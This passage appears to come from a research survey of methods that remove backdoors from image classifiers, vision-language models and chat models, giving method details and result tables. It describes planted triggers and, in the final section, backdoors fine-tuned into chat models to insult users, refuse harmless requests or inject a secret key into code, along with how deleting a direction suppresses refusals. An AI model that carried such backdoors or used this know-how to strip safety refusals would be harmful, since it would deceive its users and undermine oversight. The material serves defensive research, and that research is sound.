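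Suppose that P_c is at (0, 0) and P_t is at (10, 0). An image at (3, 4) then has an L_s of 0.6, and an image at (−3, 4) has −0.6, so training pushes images to the far side of their prototype, away from the target. Distance from the prototype doesn't affect L_s, so an image at (0.3, 0.4) also has 0.6. PGBD updates its prototype estimates at a set rate during training, so presumably a whole class can move away from the target ahead of its prototype. The images could not all be on the far side of P_c if it were always the exact average of its class. Moving the whole class away from the target might have much the same effect as the wider score margin in Logit-Margin Repulsion.

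Unlike the five losses in the previous section, this one has a term for a direction in feature space. But it uses no triggered features, so it does not directly penalise the distance between a triggered image and its clean copy. Amula and colleagues argue that even clean images produce some movement along V_c, and that penalising it strengthens the features that support the correct class. They support this with heat maps of the image regions that most affect the prediction. For patch triggers, the maps centre on the patch before the repair and on the main object afterwards. They do not report the separation before and after the repair.

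An optional step maps the prototypes into the feature space of DINO, a large pretrained vision model, and computes V_c there. This preserves more clean accuracy but leaves the attack success rate slightly higher.

### PGBD's results by trigger type

The tests include semantic triggers, which are ordinary objects or attributes in the scene. An attacker can activate the backdoor without editing the image, for example by putting on sunglasses. Amula and colleagues built three such attacks from a public set of celebrity photographs, with ten people in each. The triggers are real sunglasses that differ from photo to photo, a tattoo from a single Snapchat filter, and masks from several filters. The other tests use familiar triggers, a second patch attack called Trojan, and SIG, which overlays a wave pattern on the image and leaves the poisoned labels correct. On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned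 1% of the training data.

| Data | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets patch | 88.93% | 0.82% | 92.34% | 90.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trojan patch | 100.00% | 6.76% | 93.00% | 83.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 92.94% | 4.87% | 93.06% | 86.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | SIG | 89.04% | 0.31% | 92.90% | 87.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 97.60% | 2.36% | 89.98% | 88.54% |
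| CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 91.01% | 2.68% | 90.49% | 89.43% |
| Faces | Sunglasses | 86.19% | 4.97% | 93.33% | 71.67% |
| Faces | Tattoo | 72.10% | 2.40% | 78.40% | 86.53% |
| Faces | Mask | 99.69% | 3.33% | 69.23% | 63.46% |

The ASR falls below 7% for every trigger in the table, but the effect on clean accuracy varies widely. With sunglasses, the repaired model misclassifies more than a quarter of the clean faces. The tattoo model's clean accuracy improved, but this is weak evidence for PGBD because plain fine-tuning raised it even further, to 92.31%, evidently because the original model was not well trained.

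FT-SAM, which fine-tunes a model toward weights where small changes hardly affect the error, made the opposite tradeoff on sunglasses, keeping 89.35% clean accuracy but leaving an ASR of 25.97%. Amula and colleagues rank repairs by averaging the share of clean accuracy kept and the share of ASR removed. PGBD scores 0.86 and FT-SAM 0.83, which is close enough that the ranking depends on how much each kind of error counts.

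On CIFAR-100 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the ASR after PGBD was below 1% for all four triggers tested. On TinyImageNet, it was between 14.09% and 21.05%, and clean accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points.

An attacker can also train the model so that triggered and clean features look alike, which leaves less of a gap to find. PGBD lowered the success rate of one such attack from 98.08% to 0.34% when the trigger was a BadNets patch, without loss of clean accuracy. When the trigger was a WaNet warp, the success rate fell from 93.15% to 0.40%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.17% to 74.55%. Amula and colleagues think PGBD succeeds here because it does not need triggered images to form their own cluster.

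A variant of PGBD estimates the shift more directly. It reconstructs a trigger, adds it to clean images, and replaces the target class's prototype, P_t, with the average features of these images. This often worked less well than using the prototype. With masks as the trigger, the attack success rate remained at 56.67%, which the researchers attribute to poor reconstruction of semantic triggers.

### The smallest perturbation that changes the class

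*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) works at the layer just before the class scores. A trigger-activated change is the average difference in a neuron's activation between triggered inputs and their clean copies. At this layer, the vector of these changes is μ₁ − μ₀, the backdoor direction before scaling.

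Since the defender can't compute this vector, Iwahana and colleagues substitute another. They assume that the trigger changes the features only a little, because the attacker keeps the trigger inconspicuous, and that this small change is enough to move any image into the target class. They therefore look for the shortest vector s that has this effect on all the clean images at once. With w_k for the readout of class k, the problem is:

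minimise ½‖s‖²

subject to (w_k − w_j) · (φ(x_i) + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean image x_i

Each condition requires that class k score at least as high as class j after the perturbation. (The conditions ignore the constants in the class scores.) For each class j, only the image that is hardest to move matters. With 2,500 clean images from CIFAR-10, this reduces 22,500 conditions to nine:

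(w_k − w_j) · s ≥ m_j, where m_j = max_i [−(w_k − w_j) · φ(x_i)]

This is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software can solve. A solution is certain to exist if the differences w_k − w_j are linearly independent and there are fewer of them than features. The solution has the form

s = Σ_j λ_j (w_k − w_j), with every λ_j ≥ 0

so it is a weighted sum of differences between readouts.

The defender computes such a vector for every class and looks for one that is unusually short, on the theory that backdoor training moves the target class's boundary closer to the clean images. Each class's score is its vector's length minus the mean length, divided by the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was −1.48 in a clean model and between −2.35 and −2.92 in six backdoored ones. On TinyImageNet, it was −2.45 in the clean model and between −4.18 and −6.85 in the backdoored ones.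 The lowest score belonged to the true target class in every backdoored model. The threshold was −2.0 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and −3.5 for TinyImageNet, where −2.0 would have flagged the clean model. A defender therefore needs to know roughly which scores are normal for the data set. The method also assumes a single target class.

### Fine-tuning against the perturbation

Once the defender has s for the suspected class, the repair fine-tunes the model for 50 passes over the clean data with the loss

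L = CE(f(x), y) + β CE(softmax(Wᵀ(φ(x) + s) + b), y)

where W contains all the readouts and b the constants. The second term adds s to the features of a clean image and asks for the correct class anyway.

Since s is fixed, the network can't lower this term by shrinking the trigger's shift. It has to make the readout less sensitive along s or give clean images a wider margin. Unlike in trigger-aware unlearning, the pressure on the readout lasts until the perturbed features no longer cause errors. The repair mainly makes the gap between triggered and clean features less harmful, although it may also shrink the gap as a side effect.

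Iwahana and colleagues tested six attacks: BadNets, Trojan, Blend, WaNet, input-aware and LIRA. They poisoned 10% of the training data and gave the defender 5% of it as clean data. The table shows averages over the six attacks.

| Data and network | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Highest ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.71% | 2.43% | 93.73% | 92.24% | 10.88% (BadNets) |
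| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.54% | 1.73% | 92.20% | 89.40% | 4.68% (BadNets) |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.95% | 2.39% | 94.23% | 93.94% | 7.06% (Blend) |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.82% | 0.41% | 62.16% | 58.88% | 2.39% (input-aware) |

The 10.88% for BadNets is above chance, since LIRA's 0.11% means that the same test left out images already in the target class. More clean data made the BadNets result worse, raising the ASR from 3.53% with 1% of the training data to 10.88% with 5% and 14.18% with 10%. On GTSRB, using only 1% brought the average ASR to zero but reduced clean accuracy from 94.23% to 70.17%.

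Other repairs were sometimes better. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, FT-SAM had a lower average ASR (2.02%) and a higher clean accuracy (92.86%). On GTSRB, however, it left an average ASR of 34.09%. Feature Shift Tuning, which averaged 0.52% on CIFAR-10 in its own paper, left an average ASR of 39.93% in this test and had no effect against BadNets. The BadNets trigger here was a picture of a sunflower, and results for other methods may depend just as much on such details.

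### Whether the estimate matches the trigger

It is fairly safe to assume that the trigger shifts the features enough to change the class, since these triggers worked on nearly every image before the repair. Assuming that the shift is small is less safe, because a trigger that changes few pixels can still change the features a great deal once the network has been trained on poisoned data to respond to it. Cross-entropy loss also keeps falling as the shift grows, even after the image is classified as the target class.

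Even if the trigger's shift is fairly small, the shortest vector may point in a different direction. In the three-feature example from the first section, the clean image has features (1, 0, 0) and the trigger adds (0, 4, 0). The shortest vector that makes the target's score equal the true class's is about (−0.86, 0.27, 0.22). It works mostly by weakening the evidence for the true class, and its cosine similarity with the trigger's shift is only 0.29. This shortcut would need a longer vector in a model with many classes, because a single vector would have to weaken the evidence for every class except the target.

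For real networks, Iwahana and colleagues compared the two vectors neuron by neuron. On CIFAR-10, they plotted each neuron's true change against its value in s and described the two as strongly similar and correlated. They also ranked the neurons by each measure and found that the top ranks overlapped heavily on all three data sets, more than for earlier methods. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, cosine similarity or distance. The overlap shows that s picks out many of the right neurons, but not that it has the right length or proportions.

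There is some independent reason to expect a match. Because s is a weighted sum of readout differences, it cannot contain any part of the shift that leaves the relative class scores unchanged. This missing part may be small, since in Yang and colleagues' plots a trigger in a backdoored model moved the features almost exactly in the direction that favours the target class. The unusually short s for the target class also suggests that the backdoor has changed this route, since the clean models had no comparable outlier.

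Pruning neurons instead of fine-tuning worked less well. After the researchers pruned the neurons ranked most important by s, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 46.02%, and LIRA's was 87.60%. Ordinary fine-tuning after the pruning raised BadNets' ASR from 37.74% back to 100%. Either s fails to identify some neurons that matter, or the backdoor was spread over more neurons than were pruned. The paper doesn't include a comparison with pruning by the true changes, which would help decide between these explanations.

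Both methods also work without knowledge of the target class, so their success may not depend on an accurate estimate of the shift. In one test, Iwahana and colleagues used the perturbation for a randomly chosen class at each training step. The average ASR was 4.73% on CIFAR-10 and 3.94% on TinyImageNet, compared with 2.43% and 0.41% when they used the right class. They suggest that the right class came up often enough to remove the backdoor. But TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so the right one would come up in only about one step in 200. PGBD has a similar variant that treats each class in turn as the target, and on BadNets it left an average ASR of 0.32%, compared with 0.28% for the standard version. Perhaps a few steps with the right class are enough, or perhaps training the model to resist ordinary shifts toward many classes also weakens the backdoor. Training on every class except the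 true target would separate the two explanations, but neither paper reports such a test.

Iwahana and colleagues have therefore shown that s is useful in fine-tuning as a substitute for the trigger's shift, but not that the two are the same.

### A new repair for every trigger

For each attack in the two tables, the researchers repaired a separate model and tested it with the trigger they had planted in it. The same procedure therefore works for patches, overlays, warps, image-specific patterns and, for PGBD, sunglasses. However, these tests do not show whether a model repaired after a BadNets attack would resist any other trigger.

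A few tests include some variation in the trigger or target class within one model. The sunglasses differ between photographs, and the masks come from several filters, so a successful repair has to cover more than one exact pattern. PGBD's variant without a known target also lowered the ASR from 85.06% to 1.04% on an attack in which a single patch makes the model label each class as the next one, so one repair covered many target classes. All of these tests still used the trigger from training.

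A single repair may work against more than one trigger, because neither method uses the trigger and so neither can tailor its repair to how a particular patch looks. If two triggers send images to the same class along the same path through feature space, a repair that blocks the path should stop both. Researchers could test this by planting two different triggers with the same target class, repairing the model once, and measuring the ASR of each. A harder test would be to search the repaired model for new patterns that still send images to the target class through the backdoor.

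## Removing the backdoor direction from image models without retraining

A defender who has the trigger can find the backdoor direction by running the network on the same images with and without the trigger, rather than estimating the trigger's effect from clean images. The defender can then remove that direction from the weights with simple arithmetic and no training. Karayalçin and colleagues did this in vision transformers, mainly to test whether a single direction carries a backdoor. Another method from 2026, FIRE, uses the same kind of direction but leaves the weights unchanged and instead corrects the features of suspicious images as they pass through the network.

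### Measuring the direction in a vision transformer

The vision transformers in the study keep one vector, called a token, for each tile of 16 by 16 pixels. An extra classification token collects information about the whole image, and the classifier uses only this token's final value. In each of the network's 12 blocks, the attention part moves information between tokens and the feed-forward part processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, so it stays available to all later blocks unless another block cancels it.

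At each layer, the researchers averaged the shift from an image to its triggered copy. Scaling this average, r, gives the backdoor direction d. They computed one version of r from only the classification token and another from all the tokens joined into one vector, which can hold a different shift for each position in the image.

The models came from BackdoorBench, a public collection, and were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The attacks included SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, and BPP, which slightly reduces the number of colours.

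### Steering with the direction

Steering changes a model's features as it runs, without changing its weights. If r represents the trigger, adding r to a clean image's features should make the model predict the target class, and subtracting r from a triggered image's features should restore the correct prediction.

For this, Karayalçin and colleagues chose the layer in each model where the combined effect of adding and subtracting r rose most from the previous layer. They averaged the results over the 33 models whose attack success rate (ASR) was at least 90% before any change. Adding r to all tokens made the models classify 93.7% of clean images as the target class, close to the real trigger's 97.7%. Adding r to the classification token alone did so for 67.6% of clean images.

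Subtracting r worked less well than adding it. The models classified 53.8% of triggered images correctly when r was subtracted from all tokens, and only 21.3% when it was subtracted from the classification token alone. It is not surprising that subtraction did worse. Adding r only has to push an image past the target class's boundary, and overshooting does no harm, but subtracting r has to return the image to roughly where it would have been without the trigger, and r is an average shift that fits no single image exactly. The researchers also did not tune the strength of the steering or apply it at several layers, so steering can probably do better than these figures.

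### Deleting the direction from the weights

Weight orthogonalisation makes the change permanent. With r scaled to length one, the edit replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

A two-dimensional example shows what the edit does. Take r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). For the input (1, 2), W gives the output (4, 7), whose part along r is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. The matrix r rᵀ W has rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4), and subtracting it from W gives W_new, with rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). The same input then gives (−0.8, 0.6), whose part along r is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The edit has subtracted 8 times r from the output and kept the part at right angles to r. The part along r is zero for every input, because rᵀr = 1 and so rᵀW_new = rᵀW − (rᵀr)rᵀW = 0.

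Karayalçin and colleagues edited every matrix that writes to the stream, namely the initial embedding layer and the output matrices of all attention and feed-forward parts, because a single unedited block could put the direction back. After the edit, none of these matrices can shift a triggered image along r relative to its clean copy. This guarantees zero separation along r, which the repairs by fine-tuning do not.

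| Data set | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Recovered accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 51.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% | 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 64.7% |

Blend on CIFAR-100 accounts for most of the remaining ASR. At 5% poisoning, the edit lowered its ASR only from 99.5% to 53.9%, while the ASR of every other attack fell below 5%. The paper does not explain why. Blend's overlay looks different in every tile, so the network may detect it through several features that one direction cannot cover. However, the edit did remove the same kind of trigger on CIFAR-10.

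### Why recovered accuracy stays lower

After the edit, the models classify 64.7% of triggered images correctly, compared with 82.0% of clean ones. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to the trigger distorting the image. Their appendix supports this for some triggers. The table shows the CIFAR-100 models at 5% poisoning, including two that the averages above exclude because their original ASR was too low.

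| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy after | Recovered accuracy after | Target-class recall before | Target-class recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 80.7% | 91% | 70% |
| WaNet | 75.8% | 0.0% | 70.9% | 69.8% | 75% | 14% |
| SSBA | 98.0% | 0.1% | 82.8% | 73.6% | 89% | 74% |
| BPP | 98.2% | 0.0% | 71.7% | 64.0% | 73% | 38% |
| Trojan patch | 99.7% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 55.7% | 90% | 0% |
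| Blend | 99.5% | 53.9% | 81.9% | 22.8% | 92% | 81% |

The small BadNets patch and the slight WaNet warp hide little of the image, and recovered accuracy for both is within about a point of clean accuracy. For the Trojan patch, the gap is 26 points. Image distortion is unlikely to explain all of that gap. On TinyImageNet, recovered accuracy for the Trojan patch was 58.4% in the model with 1% poisoning but 43.7% in the one with 10%, although the two models' clean accuracies differ by only about two points and the patch presumably hides the same amount of the image in both. Heavier poisoning may create additional trigger responses that lie outside r.

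The last two columns show that the edit can damage recognition of the target class with little effect on clean accuracy. Recall is the share of clean target-class images that the model recognises. The paper does not define the column, but the values are whole percentages, as 100 test images per class would give. After the edit, the WaNet model recognises only 14% of the clean images in its target class, and the Trojan model recognises none. Since CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, losing one entirely lowers clean accuracy by no more than one point.

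A model that never predicts the target class has an ASR of zero whatever the trigger does to its features, so the Trojan model's ASR doesn't show whether the edit removed the trigger's effect. Its recovered accuracy doesn't show this either, because a model that can't predict the target class predicts the next-best class instead, which is often the true one. On TinyImageNet, by contrast, the edited Trojan models still recognised 88% to 90% of target-class images and had an ASR below 1%, so there the edit removed the trigger's effect while largely preserving the model's ability to recognise the target class.

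The damage probably occurs because r contains more than the response to the trigger. By the later layers, a backdoored network has turned the trigger into evidence for the target class, and some of this may be the same evidence that genuine members of the class produce. Kim and colleagues found a related problem in language models, where the backdoor direction overlaps with directions involved in refusing harmful requests.

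### Patches and distributed triggers at different depths

Steering at each layer in turn shows where each kind of trigger takes effect. For triggers with a fixed pattern, such as BadNets, Trojan and Blend, adding the all-token version of r already works in the earliest layers. The trigger information is still in the tiles that contain the pattern, and this version of r supplies the right shift for each tile. Steering only the classification token has almost no effect in those layers. Its effect then rises sharply over two or three layers, once attention has carried the trigger information to that token.

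This rise comes earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BPP than for the fixed patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that these triggers make small changes all over the image, which the network can detect in each token separately, whereas a patch or a Hello Kitty overlay requires different detectors at different positions. In the SSBA models the rise began around layer 5 or 6 on all three data sets. Two other architectures, DeiT and Swin, showed the same order on TinyImageNet: the direction reached the features that the classifier reads around the middle of the network for WaNet and in the last few layers for BadNets. (Swin has no classification token, so the researchers used the average over all tokens instead.)

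The early rise suggested a way to look for a backdoor without a trigger or any data. If early layers already write evidence for the target class, their output matrices should align unusually well with that class's readout. The researchers multiplied the readout c_i of each class i by the output matrices of the first few layers and added up the entries of c_iᵀW whose absolute value exceeded a threshold. A class stands out if its score exceeds the runner-up's by more than three standard deviations of the remaining scores. The test takes about a minute per model. It identified WaNet and BPP easily, was often borderline for SSBA, and failed for patches such as Trojan. It also finds only the target class, not r, the direction a defender would need to delete.

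### Whether adversarial examples use the direction

Earlier work on convolutional networks found that backdoored models tend to assign adversarial examples to the backdoor's target class. Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether these examples do so by shifting the model's activations along r. They used PGD (projected gradient descent), which changes an image in small steps that increase the model's error while keeping every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. For each image, they recorded how the attack moved the classification token at each layer and computed the cosine similarity between this movement and r.

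On CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, they attacked 3,200 clean images per model. Of these, 999 ended up in the target class in the BPP model, 175 in the BadNets model and 60 in the WaNet model. The table shows the average similarity with r for these images and for those that ended up in other classes.

| Trigger in the model | Layer 6, target class | Layer 6, other classes | Layer 11, target class | Layer 11, other classes |
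|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.73 | −0.05 |
| BPP | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| BadNets | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

In the WaNet and BPP models, the successful examples already move along r in the middle of the network. In the BadNets model, their similarity to r rises only near the end, where almost any input classified as the target would share some evidence for that class. The researchers attribute this difference to PGD being restricted to faint changes, which can produce a faint trigger but not a visible patch.

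The pattern is less regular than it appears in these three rows. In the WaNet model trained on CIFAR-10 at the same poisoning rate, the average similarity at layer 6 was only 0.13 for images that reached the target class, and it varied widely between images. On TinyImageNet with 10% poisoning, SSBA behaved like BPP, with 2,224 of 3,200 images reaching the target class and an average similarity of 0.81 at layer 6. With 5% poisoning, the similarity was 0.30.

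The researchers also ran PGD starting from triggered images. Between 20% and 50% of these returned to their original class. In the later layers, the attack moved the features strongly against r, often even when the image ended up in a third class. PGD apparently has to undo the trigger's shift before it can change the prediction, which would explain earlier reports that triggered images need more steps.

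An input without the trigger can reach the target class either by activating the planted direction r or by another path. Deleting r should stop the faint patterns that PGD found in the WaNet and BPP models from working, but should have little effect on those in the BadNets model. The study does not test this directly by running PGD on the edited models. Abad and colleagues later use the backdoor direction to guide the search for such patterns.

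### FIRE's correction during a run

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, consider a model already in use whose owner can't retrain it or change its weights. Their example is a car that reads traffic signs. A separate detector may flag a sign as suspicious, but the car still has to classify the sign correctly within milliseconds.

FIRE stands for feature-space inference-time repair. For a flagged image with features φ(x) at some layer, it computes

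φ(x) − αb

and passes the result to the rest of the network. Here b is the estimated shift and α, normally 1, sets the strength of the correction. This is the subtraction from the steering experiments, applied to convolutional networks.

To measure how well the correction can work under ideal conditions, Ahlers and colleagues first assumed the trigger was known and averaged the shift over 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, as for r. They tested seven attacks on three combinations of data set and network, applying the correction after the first convolution or one of the four blocks that follow. The table shows recovered accuracy for five of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet.

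| Trigger | Clean accuracy | No correction | After first convolution | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | After block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.84% | 5.27% | 91.12% | 91.66% | 91.63% | 91.33% | 78.64% |
| Blend | 93.57% | 0.18% | 92.97% | 90.18% | 78.83% | 67.64% | 50.55% |
| BPP | 90.99% | 0.39% | 0.72% | 82.71% | 85.70% | 84.34% | 66.62% |
| WaNet | 91.19% | 3.90% | 13.33% | 7.30% | 89.69% | 87.42% | 59.96% |
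| Input-aware | 91.28% | 2.54% | 2.66% | 4.24% | 8.84% | 22.36% | 88.13% |

At its best layer, the correction comes within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 combinations. The worst result is 84.10%, for the input-aware attack on traffic signs, where clean accuracy is 97.51%. These figures somewhat overstate the correction's performance because the best layer is known only after testing all five.

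The early results for Blend are good because convolution is linear, so subtracting the average shift after the first convolution has the same effect as subtracting it from the pixels. If α now stands for the strength of Blend's overlay k, the trigger changes the pixels of an image x by α(k − x). The average change over many images is α(k − m), where m is the average image. Subtracting this from the triggered image leaves (1 − α)x + αm, which is the original image slightly faded towards the average one. With a BadNets patch, the same subtraction fills the patch with the average colours at that spot. In both cases, FIRE removes the trigger before it can activate the backdoor.

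This can't work for a warp, whose effect on the pixels depends on the edges in each image and largely cancels out in the average. WaNet can be corrected only after block 2, where the network has apparently turned the warp's varied pixel changes into a common signal. For the input-aware trigger, this happens only after block 4. As in the vision transformers, the depth depended more on the trigger type than on the data set, so a defender who knew what kind of trigger to expect would know where to intervene.

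### Estimating the shift from flagged images

In use, FIRE has no pairs. It begins with 100 clean images, whose average features at each layer serve as a reference, and then builds its estimate from the flagged images as they arrive. The estimate is the mean of two vectors:

- The average features of the flagged images minus those of the clean images. These are different pictures, so the result also contains differences in content until there are enough images to average them out.
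- The average features of the flagged images minus those of blurred and recoloured copies of the same images. This relies on an earlier finding that such changes damage a trigger more than the genuine content.

For each flagged image, FIRE goes through the layers from first to last. At each layer, it updates the estimate, subtracts it and checks the prediction. It returns the first prediction that differs from the original, or the original if none does.

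The repair is crude for the first flagged image because the estimate comes from that image alone. Subtracting it leaves a point halfway between the average clean features and the features of the altered copy. On CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network, recovered accuracy averaged over the seven attacks was 21.83% for the first flagged image and 72.78% for the tenth. Most of the shortfall against the ideal conditions comes from the estimate and the automatic choice of layer. For Blend, recovered accuracy was 64.00% at the tenth image, compared with 92.97% with true pairs and the best layer. More images do not always help. On traffic signs, recovered accuracy for the input-aware attack fell from 71.20% at the first image to 61.89% at the tenth.

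The main comparison is with ZIP, which cleans each suspicious image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. FIRE outperformed ZIP in 9 of the 21 combinations at the first image and in all 21 at the tenth. FIRE takes about 0.2 seconds to set up and then 11 to 27 milliseconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, while ZIP takes about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds per image. ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads its border, is faster than both at 3 to 5 milliseconds. But it beat FIRE's result at the tenth image in only two combinations, both with FTrojan, a trigger hidden in the image's frequencies.

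These results depend on the detector. When 20% of the flagged images were actually clean, average accuracy on triggered images fell only to 68.52% at the tenth image. Accuracy may be lower on the clean images flagged by mistake, because FIRE looks for a layer that changes the prediction, and any change is an error if the model had already classified the image correctly.

### A permanent edit compared with a run-time correction

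Orthogonalisation edits the model's weights, so the repaired model needs no detector or extra computation, and anyone who copies the weights also gets the repair. But the edit affects every input, including clean images of the target class. FIRE leaves unflagged images exactly as they were, but a trigger still has its full effect if the detector misses it. A copy of the model without FIRE's added code is also as vulnerable as before.

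Orthogonalisation requires the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues offer it only as a test of their explanation. FIRE works without the trigger but needs examples of triggered images, so it can be used only after an attacker has started using the backdoor.

A permanent edit is possible without either if the defender has the model's earlier weights. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers models that answer questions about images, where an attacker has fine-tuned the small adapter between the image encoder and the language model. Its method, OrthoPurify, trains the original public adapter on a few clean examples for 2 to 16 steps, then compares the main directions of this harmless weight change with those of the suspect change, ΔW. Most of them nearly coincide, but in all six attacks on one of the models,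 one of the suspect change's five main directions was more than 70 degrees away from any direction in the harmless change. OrthoPurify puts the suspect directions that differ by more than 50 degrees into a matrix D and subtracts ΔW D Dᵀ from the weights. Because D Dᵀ multiplies ΔW on the right, this stops the suspect change from reading along these directions, whereas the vision-transformer edit multiplies on the left and stops matrices from writing along r. The ASR fell to nearly zero. However, a defender who has only the finished model can't compute ΔW.

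### One direction for each trigger

The vision transformer study and the FIRE study both test each repair only on the trigger used to estimate its direction. The similarities that both studies found between models concern the depth at which a type of trigger takes effect, not the direction itself.

As in the three-feature example, another trigger should fail on the orthogonalised model only if it relies on r. With FIRE, a second trigger could make the correction worse even for the first. Suppose one trigger shifts the features by (4, 0) and another by (0, 4), and both appear equally often among the flagged images. The average shift is (2, 2). Subtracting it from an image with the first trigger leaves a shift of (2, −2), which keeps half of the original shift and adds one in a direction the trigger did not affect. Ahlers and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor with several objectives may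 need several shifts, possibly at different layers, and leave this for later work.

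## Removing the backdoor direction from a language model while keeping its refusals

In some of the vision transformers, deleting the backdoor direction also destroyed the model's ability to recognise the target class. A chat model can lose something more important, its trained refusals of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that deleting a single direction from a model's weights suppresses these refusals. If the backdoor direction partly aligns with that refusal direction, orthogonalisation removes some of the refusals along with the backdoor.

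NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' method, is a form of weight orthogonalisation designed to avoid this damage. It deletes the backdoor direction at each layer while keeping four refusal-related directions fixed. It requires the trigger but no gradient descent. The paper is a preprint under peer review.

### Six backdoors in each of two models

Kim and colleagues planted backdoors in Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, two open chat models with about four billion parameters each. There were three target behaviours:

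- Insult: the model answers any prompt with "You are stupid!"
- Planted refusal: the model answers harmless requests with a stock apology. The paper calls this targeted refusal.
- Code injection: the model adds a line with a fixed secret key to any code it writes.

The trigger was either the made-up word "BadMagic" or a statement of the current year at the start of the prompt. This gives six attacks per model. The researchers planted each attack in its own copy of the model by fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. They used 1,000 to 3,000 examples, 17% to 50% of them poisoned.

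The training data for the planted refusal also contained harmful requests, with and without the trigger, each answered with an ordinary safe refusal. Without these examples, the backdoor would have produced some of the model's refusals of harmful requests, so removing it would have looked like a loss of safety.

### Estimating the backdoor and refusal directions

NEEDLE computes a separate backdoor direction b for each layer from the model's answers to 100 ordinary prompts and the same prompts with the trigger. With μ_t and μ_o for the mean activations over the triggered and ordinary responses, the direction is

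δ = μ_t − μ_o

b̃ = δ − ((μ_o · δ) / ‖μ_o‖²) μ_o

b = b̃ / ‖b̃‖

The second line removes the part along the mean ordinary activation.

Plain orthogonalisation worked better when the researchers estimated b by averaging over all the response tokens instead of using only the last token of the prompt. For Gemma's insult backdoor, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 5.50%. On Qwen, it lowered the ASR from 9.00% to 2.50%.

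Kim and colleagues interpreted b by finding the words it makes more likely. These included "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult backdoor, and "KEY" and "SECRET" for code injection. Pieces of the trigger word, such as "MAGIC", also appeared, so b reflects both the trigger and the planted behaviour.

The refusal directions come from the backdoored model's responses to harmful prompts. A classifier sorts these into refusals and compliant answers, and the researchers form 100 pairs, each with a refusal and a compliant answer to a different prompt of the same kind. The main refusal direction r is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, with the component along their midpoint removed. A singular value decomposition then finds the three directions in which the differences within pairs vary most around their mean. These three directions and r are orthogonal, and together they form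 the columns of a matrix R and span the refusal subspace.

The researchers then checked whether these directions control refusals by changing the activations in one middle layer. Adding r raised Gemma's refusal rate from 1.6% to 34.4% on harmful requests it had previously answered. On requests it had previously refused, deleting r lowered the rate from 95.3% to 48.4%, deleting the other three directions lowered it to 26.6%, and deleting all four lowered it to 18.0%. Removing equally large components along random directions also lowered the rate, but only to between 56.3% and 81.3%. The pattern on Qwen was the same but weaker. Protecting only r would therefore leave much of the refusal behaviour unprotected.

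The table shows how closely b aligns with r and with the whole refusal subspace, averaged over the layers that NEEDLE edits. Alignment with the subspace is the highest cosine similarity between b and any direction in it.

| Backdoor | Gemma, r alone | Gemma, all four | Qwen, r alone | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Planted refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
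| Code injection | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

These models' residual streams have roughly 2,500 dimensions, so a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.04 with a four-dimensional subspace. Even the code backdoor overlaps with refusal more than would be expected by chance.

### An edit that leaves the refusal directions alone

For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, NEEDLE computes

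u = b − R Rᵀ b

W₁ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

R Rᵀ b is the part of b inside the refusal subspace, so u is the part outside it. The row vector bᵀW gives how strongly each input to the matrix produces output along b. The edit cancels that output by subtracting a multiple of u, which has no component along any refusal direction.

The new matrix W₁ meets both of the method's requirements. It has no output along b (bᵀW₁ = 0) because bᵀu = ‖u‖², and its output along the refusal directions is unchanged (RᵀW₁ = RᵀW) because Rᵀu = 0.

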